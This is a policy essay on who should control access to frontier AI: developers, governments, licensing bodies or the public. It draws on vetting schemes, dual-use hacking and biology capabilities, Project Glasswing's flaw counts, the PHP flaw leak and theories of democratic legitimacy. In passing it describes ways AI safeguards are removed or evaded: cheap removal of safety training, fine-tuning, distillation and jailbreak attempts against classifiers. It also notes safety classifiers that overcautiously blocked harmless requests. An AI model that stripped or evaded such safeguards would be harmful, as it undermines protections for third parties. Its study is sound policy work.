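# Who should control access to powerful AI systems: developers, governments, licensed users or the public

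## What access to an AI system means and who can grant it

Access to an AI system is the permission and practical ability to use it at a stated level of capability and with stated safeguards. Anyone with an internet connection can open an account for most of the systems people use every day. But some of the most capable models can find unknown flaws in widely used software, or assist biological research that could also help a weapons maker, and leading developers reserve certain versions for organisations they have vetted. The gatekeeper, meaning whoever decides who gets a given level of access, is currently usually the company that built the model and sometimes a government, but there is no agreement that it should be either.

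Most proposals for a better arrangement take one of three forms. A developer or a state could grant access to trusted operators, which are people or organisations whose identity, purpose and security it has vetted. The law could require users to hold a professional licence, as pilots do, which they would earn by showing competence and which an authority could withdraw. Or the people affected could decide who gets access, by a vote or another democratic procedure. Some people think nobody should control access at all. It helps to define access before comparing these proposals.

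### Degrees of access

A developer has options between publishing a model and keeping it closed. Early debate focused on those two choices, which Elizabeth Seger and colleagues called a false dichotomy in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), pointing to a gradient of options drawn up by the researcher Irene Solaiman. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into three parts: which component of the model a person gets, what the person may do with it, and which group the person belongs to. A developer can give different groups different access. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, give the example of a company that gives a government safety institute the model's weights, lets trusted researchers adapt the model, and offers the public a chat window.

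A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into an output, so anyone with a copy of them has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and reuse. Four degrees of access matter most for the question of control.

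In ordinary use with safeguards, the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and the user sends it requests through an app or another program. Training has taught the model to refuse some requests, and separate filters may stop others. The developer can watch the traffic, slow it down or cut it off.

**Use with reduced refusals** keeps the same hosting, but the developer relaxes some safeguards for approved users, so the model answers sensitive requests from them that it declines from others. In a narrower variant, customers benefit from the model but can't instruct it freely. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one such product, a scanner that looks for flaws in a customer's code. Enterprise customers of Anthropic, the developer, can run the scanner on a restricted model without the vetting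 required to use that model directly.

**Fine-tuning** lets the user change how a model behaves by training it further on examples they choose. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft better medical notes. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's safeguards, even when the examples are harmless. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service can still detect an attempt to remove the safeguards, and can then close the user's account.

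A model has open weights when anyone can download and run it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that a developer cannot monitor a downloaded copy, limit its rate of use, revoke access to it, apply safety updates, investigate abuse or retire it. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies already saved or posted elsewhere remain in use.

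The developer's own staff also have access, often the widest, and no one outside the company has to approve it. People can also gain more access than the developer intended. Someone could steal weights that a developer meant to keep private, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case up to December 2025. Customers with ordinary access can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. According to Anthropic, this happens on an industrial scale, and the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

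### One model in two forms: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, offers Claude Fable to all customers and Claude Mythos only to vetted organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement of the latest versions, describes the two as the same underlying model. They also cost the same, so the difference between their customers is Anthropic's approval.

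The mechanism dates from June 2026, when Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no substitution, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. Anthropic can also reduce refusals in one field without changing them in another. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the first Mythos 5 customers, and planned the reverse for a small number of biologists, removing the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeping the cybersecurity ones.

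How much the public version lacks depends on the task. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research. On offensive hacking tasks, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress in Anthropic's June tests, though nobody was trying to get round them and Anthropic had set the system to block requests outright instead of passing them to Opus. Anthropic also paid outsiders to try to get round the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

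Software thus separates public from vetted access, but it sometimes blocks harmless requests and allows harmful ones, and the developer can adjust it. Anthropic admitted in June that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests. Help Net Security reported that in early testing of Fable 5.2, blocks fell by about 55% from the previous version, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology. Anthropic rates the new safeguards as equally robust. The change let members of the public do more with the model without applying for access, and Anthropic did not need an outside body's approval to make it.

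Vetted users also remain subject to conditions after they are admitted. By default, Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, including attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. The provider can also end access, because the model stays on hosted computers. Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 and later restored it, which no publisher of open weights could have done.

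### Dual use

Safeguards of this kind are awkward because many of the abilities involved are dual-use, meaning the same skill can serve protection or harm. Before the release of Fable, an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have crashed any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who repaired the flaw. A criminal would have needed to search the code in the same way, and would have differed only in what they did with the flaw once they found it.

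The biological example concerns adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Accurate predictions speed up work on therapies, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test is limited evidence of how well the models would do on harder design work.

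In both cases the wording of a request reveals little about the intention behind it. A gatekeeper who looks only at requests has to choose between letting dangerous ones through and turning away people with good reasons for asking. At its launch Fable passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, which protected against misuse but disadvantaged a great many ordinary scientists. Vetting looks at the person asking instead, but identity papers and an employer's name are only indirect evidence of what that person will do.

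### Three separate decisions

When access depends on the person, someone has to set the admission rules, such as whether independent researchers may apply or only companies. Someone also has to decide whether a particular applicant meets those rules, and what purposes the system may serve once the applicant is admitted. Public debate often treats these three decisions as one. The power to set purposes is called direction of use, and it is separate from permission to use the system.

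Control over access can be divided among several parties, as in Anthropic's vetting scheme for security professionals. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company writes the criteria and judges most applications itself, but it reviews candidates for the highest tier together with the US government. An approved organisation's administrator then chooses which employees get access. Anthropic forbids certain uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference, and its general usage policy continues to apply. A higher tier lets a security team do more but gives it no authority over which uses are forbidden.

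Military contracts show more clearly the difference between having access to a system and deciding what it is used for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supplies the US Defense Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's contracts bar mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions. The department has access, but OpenAI claims a veto over those purposes, while its published principles say companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". That wording doesn't specify who else should make them. A veto also gives OpenAI some direction over use, though a limited amount, since it rules out some purposes and lets the customer choose among the rest.

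A parliament can also direct how AI is used, by outlawing a use, without running a model itself. How well such a ban can be enforced depends on how much access users have. A developer that hosts a model can look for forbidden uses and withdraw the service. Someone who downloads open weights can, in practice, choose what to use the model for. Licence terms and the general law still apply, but whoever wants to enforce them must first find out what the user is doing.

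### Who the candidates are

Each decision could fall to a developer, a government, a licensing body, the public or nobody, and more than one of these may apply to a single system. The table shows what each would do.

| Candidate | Admission rules | Individual applicants | Purposes of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publishes its own criteria | Reviews applications and can withdraw access | Writes usage policies and contract terms |
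| Government | Passes laws or issues orders | Approves or refuses named organisations | Outlaws some uses; as a customer, chooses its own |
| Licensing body | Sets a standard of competence and conduct | Examines applicants, suspends or removes licence holders | Limits a licence to certain kinds of work |
| Public | Votes on the rules, or chooses a panel to draft them | Could delegate cases to a panel, much as courts use juries | Votes on what to permit and forbid |
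| Nobody | None after the weights are out | None | Each user decides, within the law |

The "nobody" in the last row applies only after the weights are published. Somebody, usually the developer, first decides to publish them, and that decision binds everyone else because nobody can reverse it.

Much of the literature is about the rules for access, and less of it is about applicants or their purposes. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of AI system, each with its own conditions of access, and compare ways of assigning systems to them. Developers can act fast, but no one independent checks their work. Regulators have authority, but they are slow and their thresholds are coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, with an international standards organisation publishing the criteria. This body would decide which systems need vetted users,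 but somebody would still have to judge whether a given laboratory or security firm qualifies, which requires different knowledge and many more decisions.

Kembery and Reed complained in 2024 that developers' decisions about access were ad hoc and opaque, and noted that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining a trusted party. Two years later, Anthropic was publishing the documents that each type of applicant must supply. Published criteria let applicants see why they were rejected, but publishing them does not settle whether the company should be the one to set them.

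### The position in December 2026

By December 2026, developers and the US government jointly controlled access to the most capable American models, on terms that were only partly public. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own vetting programmes. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, had reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, pointed out in October that the government had still not published its framework, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The auditors are to monitor the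 safety of models, not decide who may use them. Independent bodies of the kind that Toh and Jain want were still a proposal, and nobody controlled access to open-weight models once the files were public.

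## Should access be restricted at all?

The vetting schemes of 2026 assume that somebody should decide who may use the most capable models. People normally buy and use software without asking permission, so anyone who wants to restrict access has to justify it. The usual justification is that a model could help one user do serious harm to people who never agreed to the risk. Stated in full, the argument needs five premises:

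1. The system can enable grave harm to third parties.
2. Access to it adds marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do without it.
3. The people excluded cannot get the same ability elsewhere while the restriction lasts.
4. Milder means are not enough, such as legal liability, monitoring, or safeguards that refuse everybody alike.
5. The harm prevented outweighs the cost to the people excluded.

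The argument fails if any premise is false. Each premise is about a particular model at a particular time, so a restriction that is justified when a developer announces a model may no longer be justified six months later. The best evidence so far comes from hacking, where researchers can count flaws, repairs and attacks.

### Grave harm and marginal risk

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had already used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It also found a way to forge security certificates by exploiting wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. A criminal could have used them to make a fake bank website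 look legitimate. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

Attackers have started to make serious use of AI. In November, Google's threat researchers found that at least one group had fully automated turning new patches into working attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

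Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of the flaws recorded in 2026. About 95,000 flaws received a public identification number that year up to mid-November, and according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), only around 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The security firm VulnCheck traced 442 of the year's numbered flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. These figures are only partly reassuring, because an attacker may need just one good flaw, and a flaw that defenders repair in time never reaches the list. We also can't infer from them what attackers would have done with an unrestricted Mythos.

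Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can now download, is a useful comparison for marginal risk. British and American government testers gave it 41 tasks built on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing on any of them, while the most capable comparison models did so on 20 on average. The testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the American closed models, so those models' results reflect what they can do for an unrestricted user, not what the public versions allow.

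However, Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a network, so marginal risk depends on the task. At the time of the tests, withholding the best closed models denied people a good deal of browser-hacking ability they couldn't get elsewhere, but it did much less to prevent the kind of network intrusion a free model could already carry out.

### Open weights and the head start

One objection to restricting access is that a developer that restricts its own model only delays attackers, while law-abiding people go without it in the meantime. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Anthropic accepted the factual part of this objection in May, when it predicted that many companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview.

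The delay can vary because it depends on what a few developers decide to publish and what their governments allow. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. The effect on open-weight models is uncertain, but the supply of capable free models could shrink as well as grow.

Supporters of restriction reply with what is usually called the head-start argument. They argue that the ability to find flaws will spread whatever any one developer does, but that defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws. If defenders get it first, they can repair many flaws before attackers can find them. Those repairs last, so even a short restriction has a lasting benefit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the company's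 own programme as giving defenders "a window of time".

The head-start argument depends heavily on whether different people using similar models find the same flaws. If they do, each repair removes a flaw that an attacker would soon have found. If they mostly find different ones, defenders can repair thousands and still leave attackers with plenty. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote machines, have seen several cases in which a second researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Hackaday reports that they now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Their experience supports the head-start argument, but it also means that defenders may not have long to repair a flaw once they find it.

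### Project Glasswing's record of flaws and fixes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the largest test of the idea, on 7 April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations it had selected. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The partners searched their own software, while Anthropic searched open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

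Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These companies own their code and employ engineers to repair it. There is no public count of how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed.

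Open-source projects have moved more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, which had patched 629, according to the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in total, some of which had not yet been reviewed.

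VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher count, based on the public ledger in which Anthropic records the status of each finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the breakdown: 217 marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), also for VulnCheck, had counted 202 fixes two months earlier, so the ledger gained only 15 in that time.

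The estimated time to clear the backlog depends heavily on the count and dates used. Each estimate in the table is the number of open reports divided by the rate of fixing in that period, assuming that Anthropic reports nothing new.

| Count | Period | Fixes in the period | Reports still open | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, recent pace | 8 September to 2 November (55 days) | 15 | 4,866 | About 49 years |
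| VulnCheck, pace since launch | 7 April to 2 November (209 days) | 217 | 4,866 | About 13 years |
| Anthropic's dashboard | 22 May to 2 November (164 days) | 532 | 4,458 | About 3 years 9 months |

The 49-year figure is the least reliable. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so the 15 new entries in eight weeks may reflect the timing of updates as much as the pace of repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and found that the 217 are a subset of the 629. The 629 include every fix maintainers have released, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. Neither number includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ends its analysis by advertising its products. This may explain the analysis's tone, but the individual figures are correct.

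Some of the open reports don't describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its findings to maintainers without having an outside firm check them first, and warns that these may include false positives. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. The other six were real but minor. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total.

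VulnCheck appears to be mistaken when it also reads the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the count is little evidence of what outsiders have found.

Even on Anthropic's more generous count, the backlog is growing. Between May and November it reported about 21 flaws a day to open-source maintainers, who patched about three. Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Most of the people who do this work on JavaScript projects are unpaid, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). The group that handles security reports for many of those projects stopped work from 17 September to 6 October so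 that its volunteers could rest.

So the head start has helped organisations with paid engineers a lot, and the volunteer projects they rely on rather less. In May, Anthropic made wider release conditional on stronger safeguards, not on repairs. In June it judged that it had met that condition and launched Claude Fable to all customers. If a restriction is meant to let defenders finish their repairs, one would expect whoever controls access to say how much repair is enough.

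### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, working on an audit funded by OpenAI, used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find two flaws that could let an outsider take over a web server. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, also found them, using models from Google and OpenAI. The faulty code dated from 2012 or earlier. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* reports that three teams then found the flaws independently within about five weeks.

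People disagree about how much of this was the AI's doing. Wiz's co-founder thought that humans would probably never have found the flaws. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* said that a person had decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that experts had known about this class of bug for decades but thought it too hard to exploit. That suggests the models contributed most by making a difficult attack practical.

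The researchers kept the flaws secret while PHP's maintainers prepared a fix for late October, but the details leaked. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon as saying it recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. The maintainers rushed out the fix on 21 October. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, and millions by that night. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that could not install the fix to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services were among those that went offline.

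Far fewer attacks succeeded. The hosting company Webglobe told Lupa.cz that most of the suspicious traffic came from scanners checking for vulnerable servers, and PHP's security team found no working attack among the samples that circulated immediately after the announcement. The first confirmed break-ins came on 24 October, on decoy servers that researchers had set up. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* cautions that real victims often come to light weeks or months later. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet.

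The case partly supports the head-start argument. Defenders found the flaws first and had roughly two months to prepare, and Cloudflare put protections in place in the last hours before the announcement. But the head start ended early because knowledge of the flaws leaked, and controls on access to the models could not have prevented that. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that a second leak within a month forced Calif to announce a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, on 17 November, before it had planned to.

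Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. That is easier than discovering the flaw, and Google's finding shows that AI can now do it unaided. Once a fix is public, safety depends on how fast people install it. More than a third of PHP websites were running versions for which PHP issued no official fix, though other developers adapted the fix for many of them.

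### Whether milder means would do

Legal liability is the least intrusive alternative, since it leaves everyone free to use a model and punishes those who do harm with it. But it works poorly when nobody can identify the person responsible. Amazon traced the attempt of 17 October to a commercial anonymising service but could not establish who was behind it. Monitoring is another alternative, but developers often recognise misuse only after the model has answered, and they can monitor only the models they host.

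Safeguards that apply to everyone are a more serious alternative to vetting. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview, which implied that access had to be restricted. Weeks later it released Fable to the public with classifiers that block most hacking work. By Anthropic's own judgment, then, a milder measure had replaced part of the restriction within about two months. But the classifiers also block legitimate security researchers, who still need vetting to get around them.

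Developers can also share a model's results instead of the model, as Anthropic has done since August 2026 with its code scanner. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but can't ask the model for an attack. This is of little use to people who test defences by attacking them, but it covers what most companies need.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the data and exercises used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, but kept general programming skills. The company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In effect, it applied a test of marginal risk to its own release. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained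 with that material.

Removing hacking skills from a model needs no gatekeeper to judge applicants, and it still has an effect after the weights are public, when monitoring is impossible. Refusals alone would not have been enough, since government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the new model's gain over Kimi K3, which had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

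There are two likely reasons. First, finding a flaw depends largely on understanding code, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep. Second, Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the new model started with whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. Removing training material also makes the model less useful to defenders, including the owners of neglected older systems whom Moonshot hopes open weights will help.

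Together, these measures leave much less need for vetting than there was in April. The remaining case is for restricting direct use of versions of the strongest models that refuse fewer requests.

### The cost of exclusion

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the best-known argument that restricting access would do more harm than it prevented. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most advanced models. Howard wrote that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as nobody can make a pen that can't be used to write a blackmail note. A regulator that insists on safe models will therefore have to deny people access to the models themselves and allow them only a narrow service.

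Howard argued that restricting access would still leave the full model with people inside the companies. If AI became very powerful, he expected them to gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments supposed to regulate them. Others would then try to get the model by theft or bribery, train their own at great expense, or work their way into the companies and agencies that controlled it. Restriction would therefore favour the rich and the unscrupulous. He proposed instead to regulate risky uses, protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories, and let the public use open models to help find and counter threats.

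Some of Howard's predictions have come true. By 2026 the most capable model was a different product from the one on general sale, although Anthropic had separated them on its own initiative, not because of a licensing law. But the public was shut out less than Howard feared. Anyone can download a model that is months behind the best, although running one that large takes expensive hardware. As far as is publicly known, theft had not become the usual way to get a powerful model. Howard also expected AI to help identify what needed protecting, and Glasswing used AI for this, though with a restricted model.

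Howard's argument is strongest against broad, permanent restrictions. A head start of a few months in one field gives insiders only a temporary advantage. But if each new model brings a new head start, the public will always be behind the insiders. How this affects power inside AI companies is a question about developers as gatekeepers.

Closed systems would also distribute the benefits of AI unequally, according to a 2024 essay from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. Its examples include a Māori organisation that uses open-source technology to preserve its language, and open models for Korean. None of these users needs a model that can break into a browser, so a restriction on hacking alone would do them little harm. It would do more harm to small security firms and independent researchers, who need such a model and are least able to pass a vetting process designed around large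 organisations.

Another objection to restricting access doesn't depend on weighing harms and benefits. In a free society, people may generally use tools for lawful purposes without showing that they deserve to, and the state punishes those who misuse them. Vetting reverses this order, because honest applicants have to prove their good intentions before they get access. The objection puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, but it doesn't rule out every restriction. Most people accept controls on explosives, for example.

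Montana wrote that burden into law in April 2025 with its Right to Compute Act, and legislators in New Hampshire have proposed a similar constitutional right. Under the Montana act, the state government may limit people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if the limit is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. To defend an access rule under this standard, a state would have to make much the same argument as the five premises, showing a grave danger and explaining why nothing milder would work. A rule covering only unrestricted hacking ability might meet the standard, while a general requirement to register before using advanced AI probably would not. The act does not affect the restrictions of 2026, because it binds only Montana's government. A private company can still turn an applicant away without giving a reason,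 and a state law cannot override a federal one.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and people and organisations to adapt more slowly. Glasswing's figures fit that view, since there are too few people to check and repair flaws. Resilience and restriction can go together, and the head start from restricting access is only useful if somebody uses it to make repairs. But the two compete for attention, and restrictions can be announced much more quickly.

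PHP illustrates what resilience would involve. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem since 2024, but did not think it urgent and kept debating how to fix it without breaking other software. The foundation responsible for the language had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

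## What makes a decision about access legitimate

A restriction on hacking ability might prevent much harm with few drawbacks, but people could still ask what right Anthropic or the White House had to impose it. When Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, it left out most of the people who depend on the software that the model could break. Those people had no say in the choice and could not reverse it.

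A decision-maker has democratic legitimacy when its right to make binding decisions comes from being authorised by, and accountable to, the people those decisions bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes the normative sense of "legitimacy" from a descriptive one, in which a power is legitimate if the people under it generally believe that its holder uses it rightfully. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the descriptive sense and gives the example of social media platforms, which let far more people publish, though the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules. Such beliefs matter because people cooperate with rules they accept. But the beliefs can be mistaken, so a gatekeeper can have public confidence it has not earned.

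*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) gives grounds for doubting that a company selling access to AI, like any other seller, needs nobody's authorisation to turn a customer away. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. In Lazar's view, all such power needs justifying, whether a state or a company holds it, and the demands rise with the stakes. A customer refused by a baker can walk to the next shop, but if a developer refuses a security team the only model able to find a certain kind of flaw, the team's clients, who were never party to the sale, are left exposed as well.

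For any power, Lazar asks what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. The evidence about flaws and repairs is relevant to the purpose of a restriction, but has little bearing on how the power to restrict access is used or who holds it.

### Legality, good outcomes and popularity

A decision can be lawful without being democratically legitimate. British women could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918, but the laws Parliament passed before then were still valid. Similarly, a developer that rejects an applicant for access without explanation usually breaks no law.

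Good results don't give someone the right to decide. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) argues this with the example of a vigilante who punishes a guilty man after a jury has acquitted him. The vigilante gets the right result but still acts wrongly. Estlund also thinks the quality of decisions matters. A coin toss treats everyone equally, since nobody can influence the outcome, but few people would accept laws made that way. In his account, a procedure has authority partly because it tends to produce good decisions, and those decisions bind people even when one is wrong. The philosopher Fabienne Peter gives quality more weight, arguing that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will. Her test case is an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change.

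Popularity is harder to separate from legitimacy, because democracies count votes. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* describes a town that votes on everything anyone wants to build there. If 80% of the residents are Catholic and 10% are Muslim, the town may well never have a mosque. Masley also asks whether a product should disappear because half the population hates it and only a quarter likes it. A majority can exceed its authority in such cases, and it could do so in a vote on access, for instance by shutting out researchers from an unpopular country. Popularity with customers is even weaker evidence of legitimacy, because a company's product usually affects other people too.

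### Two senses of "democratising AI"

Companies often describe wide availability as democracy. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four uses of the phrase "democratising AI": spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, or the power to govern it. The first three concern how many people get something, while the fourth concerns who decides, and it can conflict with the others because the public may prefer to restrict a system. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* (Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues) gives the example of a 1950s toy laboratory that supplied children with uranium. Few people think that the rules against such kits made society less democratic.

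Seger and colleagues give the closer example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. It would directly benefit a small number of pharmaceutical researchers, but someone could easily repurpose it to look for new toxins. A public body could license a few laboratories to use the tool and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. The benefits would then be widely shared even though few people had access. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence and that wider access is democratic only if the people affected would choose it.

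This applies to open weights as well. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended publishing its models by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the technology. Seger and colleagues point out that Mostaque was defending the company's own decision and did not say who ought to make such decisions. No electorate had authorised the company's decision either. A better argument for openness is that people can hold the powerful to account only if they have comparable tools. But that argument concerns the effects of wide access on democracy, and it depends on the tools and effects in question. Widespread access to AI does not automatically give people control over how companies build and use it, as Zimmermann states in the description of a talk, *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI* (2026).

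Even the demand for more say has critics. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, on five grounds:

- nothing about AI creates a demand for legitimacy that broad participation would answer;
- it would duplicate existing structures of government;
- it uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own;
- it would create moral blind spots;
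- it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to call for it.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight common arguments against democratising AI that they regard as misconceptions.

The disagreement over access is narrower than the titles suggest. Thousands of applications a year are far too many for a public vote, and no serious proposal calls for one. Himmelreich's objections are compatible with an agency that answers to a legislature and decides applications under published rules. They apply more strongly to asking large numbers of people to deliberate about each new model.

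### The argument from expertise

An old objection to giving the public a say is that most people don't know enough. In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato imagines a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard but somewhat deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors fight over who should steer, though none of them has learned how. They drug the owner, take the stores, and praise as a navigator anyone who helps them get control. They dismiss the one person who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds as a useless stargazer. Readers usually take the owner to stand for the people and the sailors for the politicians who court them.

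Philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy". Applied to access, the argument for it runs as follows:

1. Some decisions about who may use a powerful AI system are better than others.
2. Some people judge these matters more reliably than the rest.
3. People who judge more reliably should have authority over those who judge less reliably.
4. So the people who judge access most reliably should decide it.

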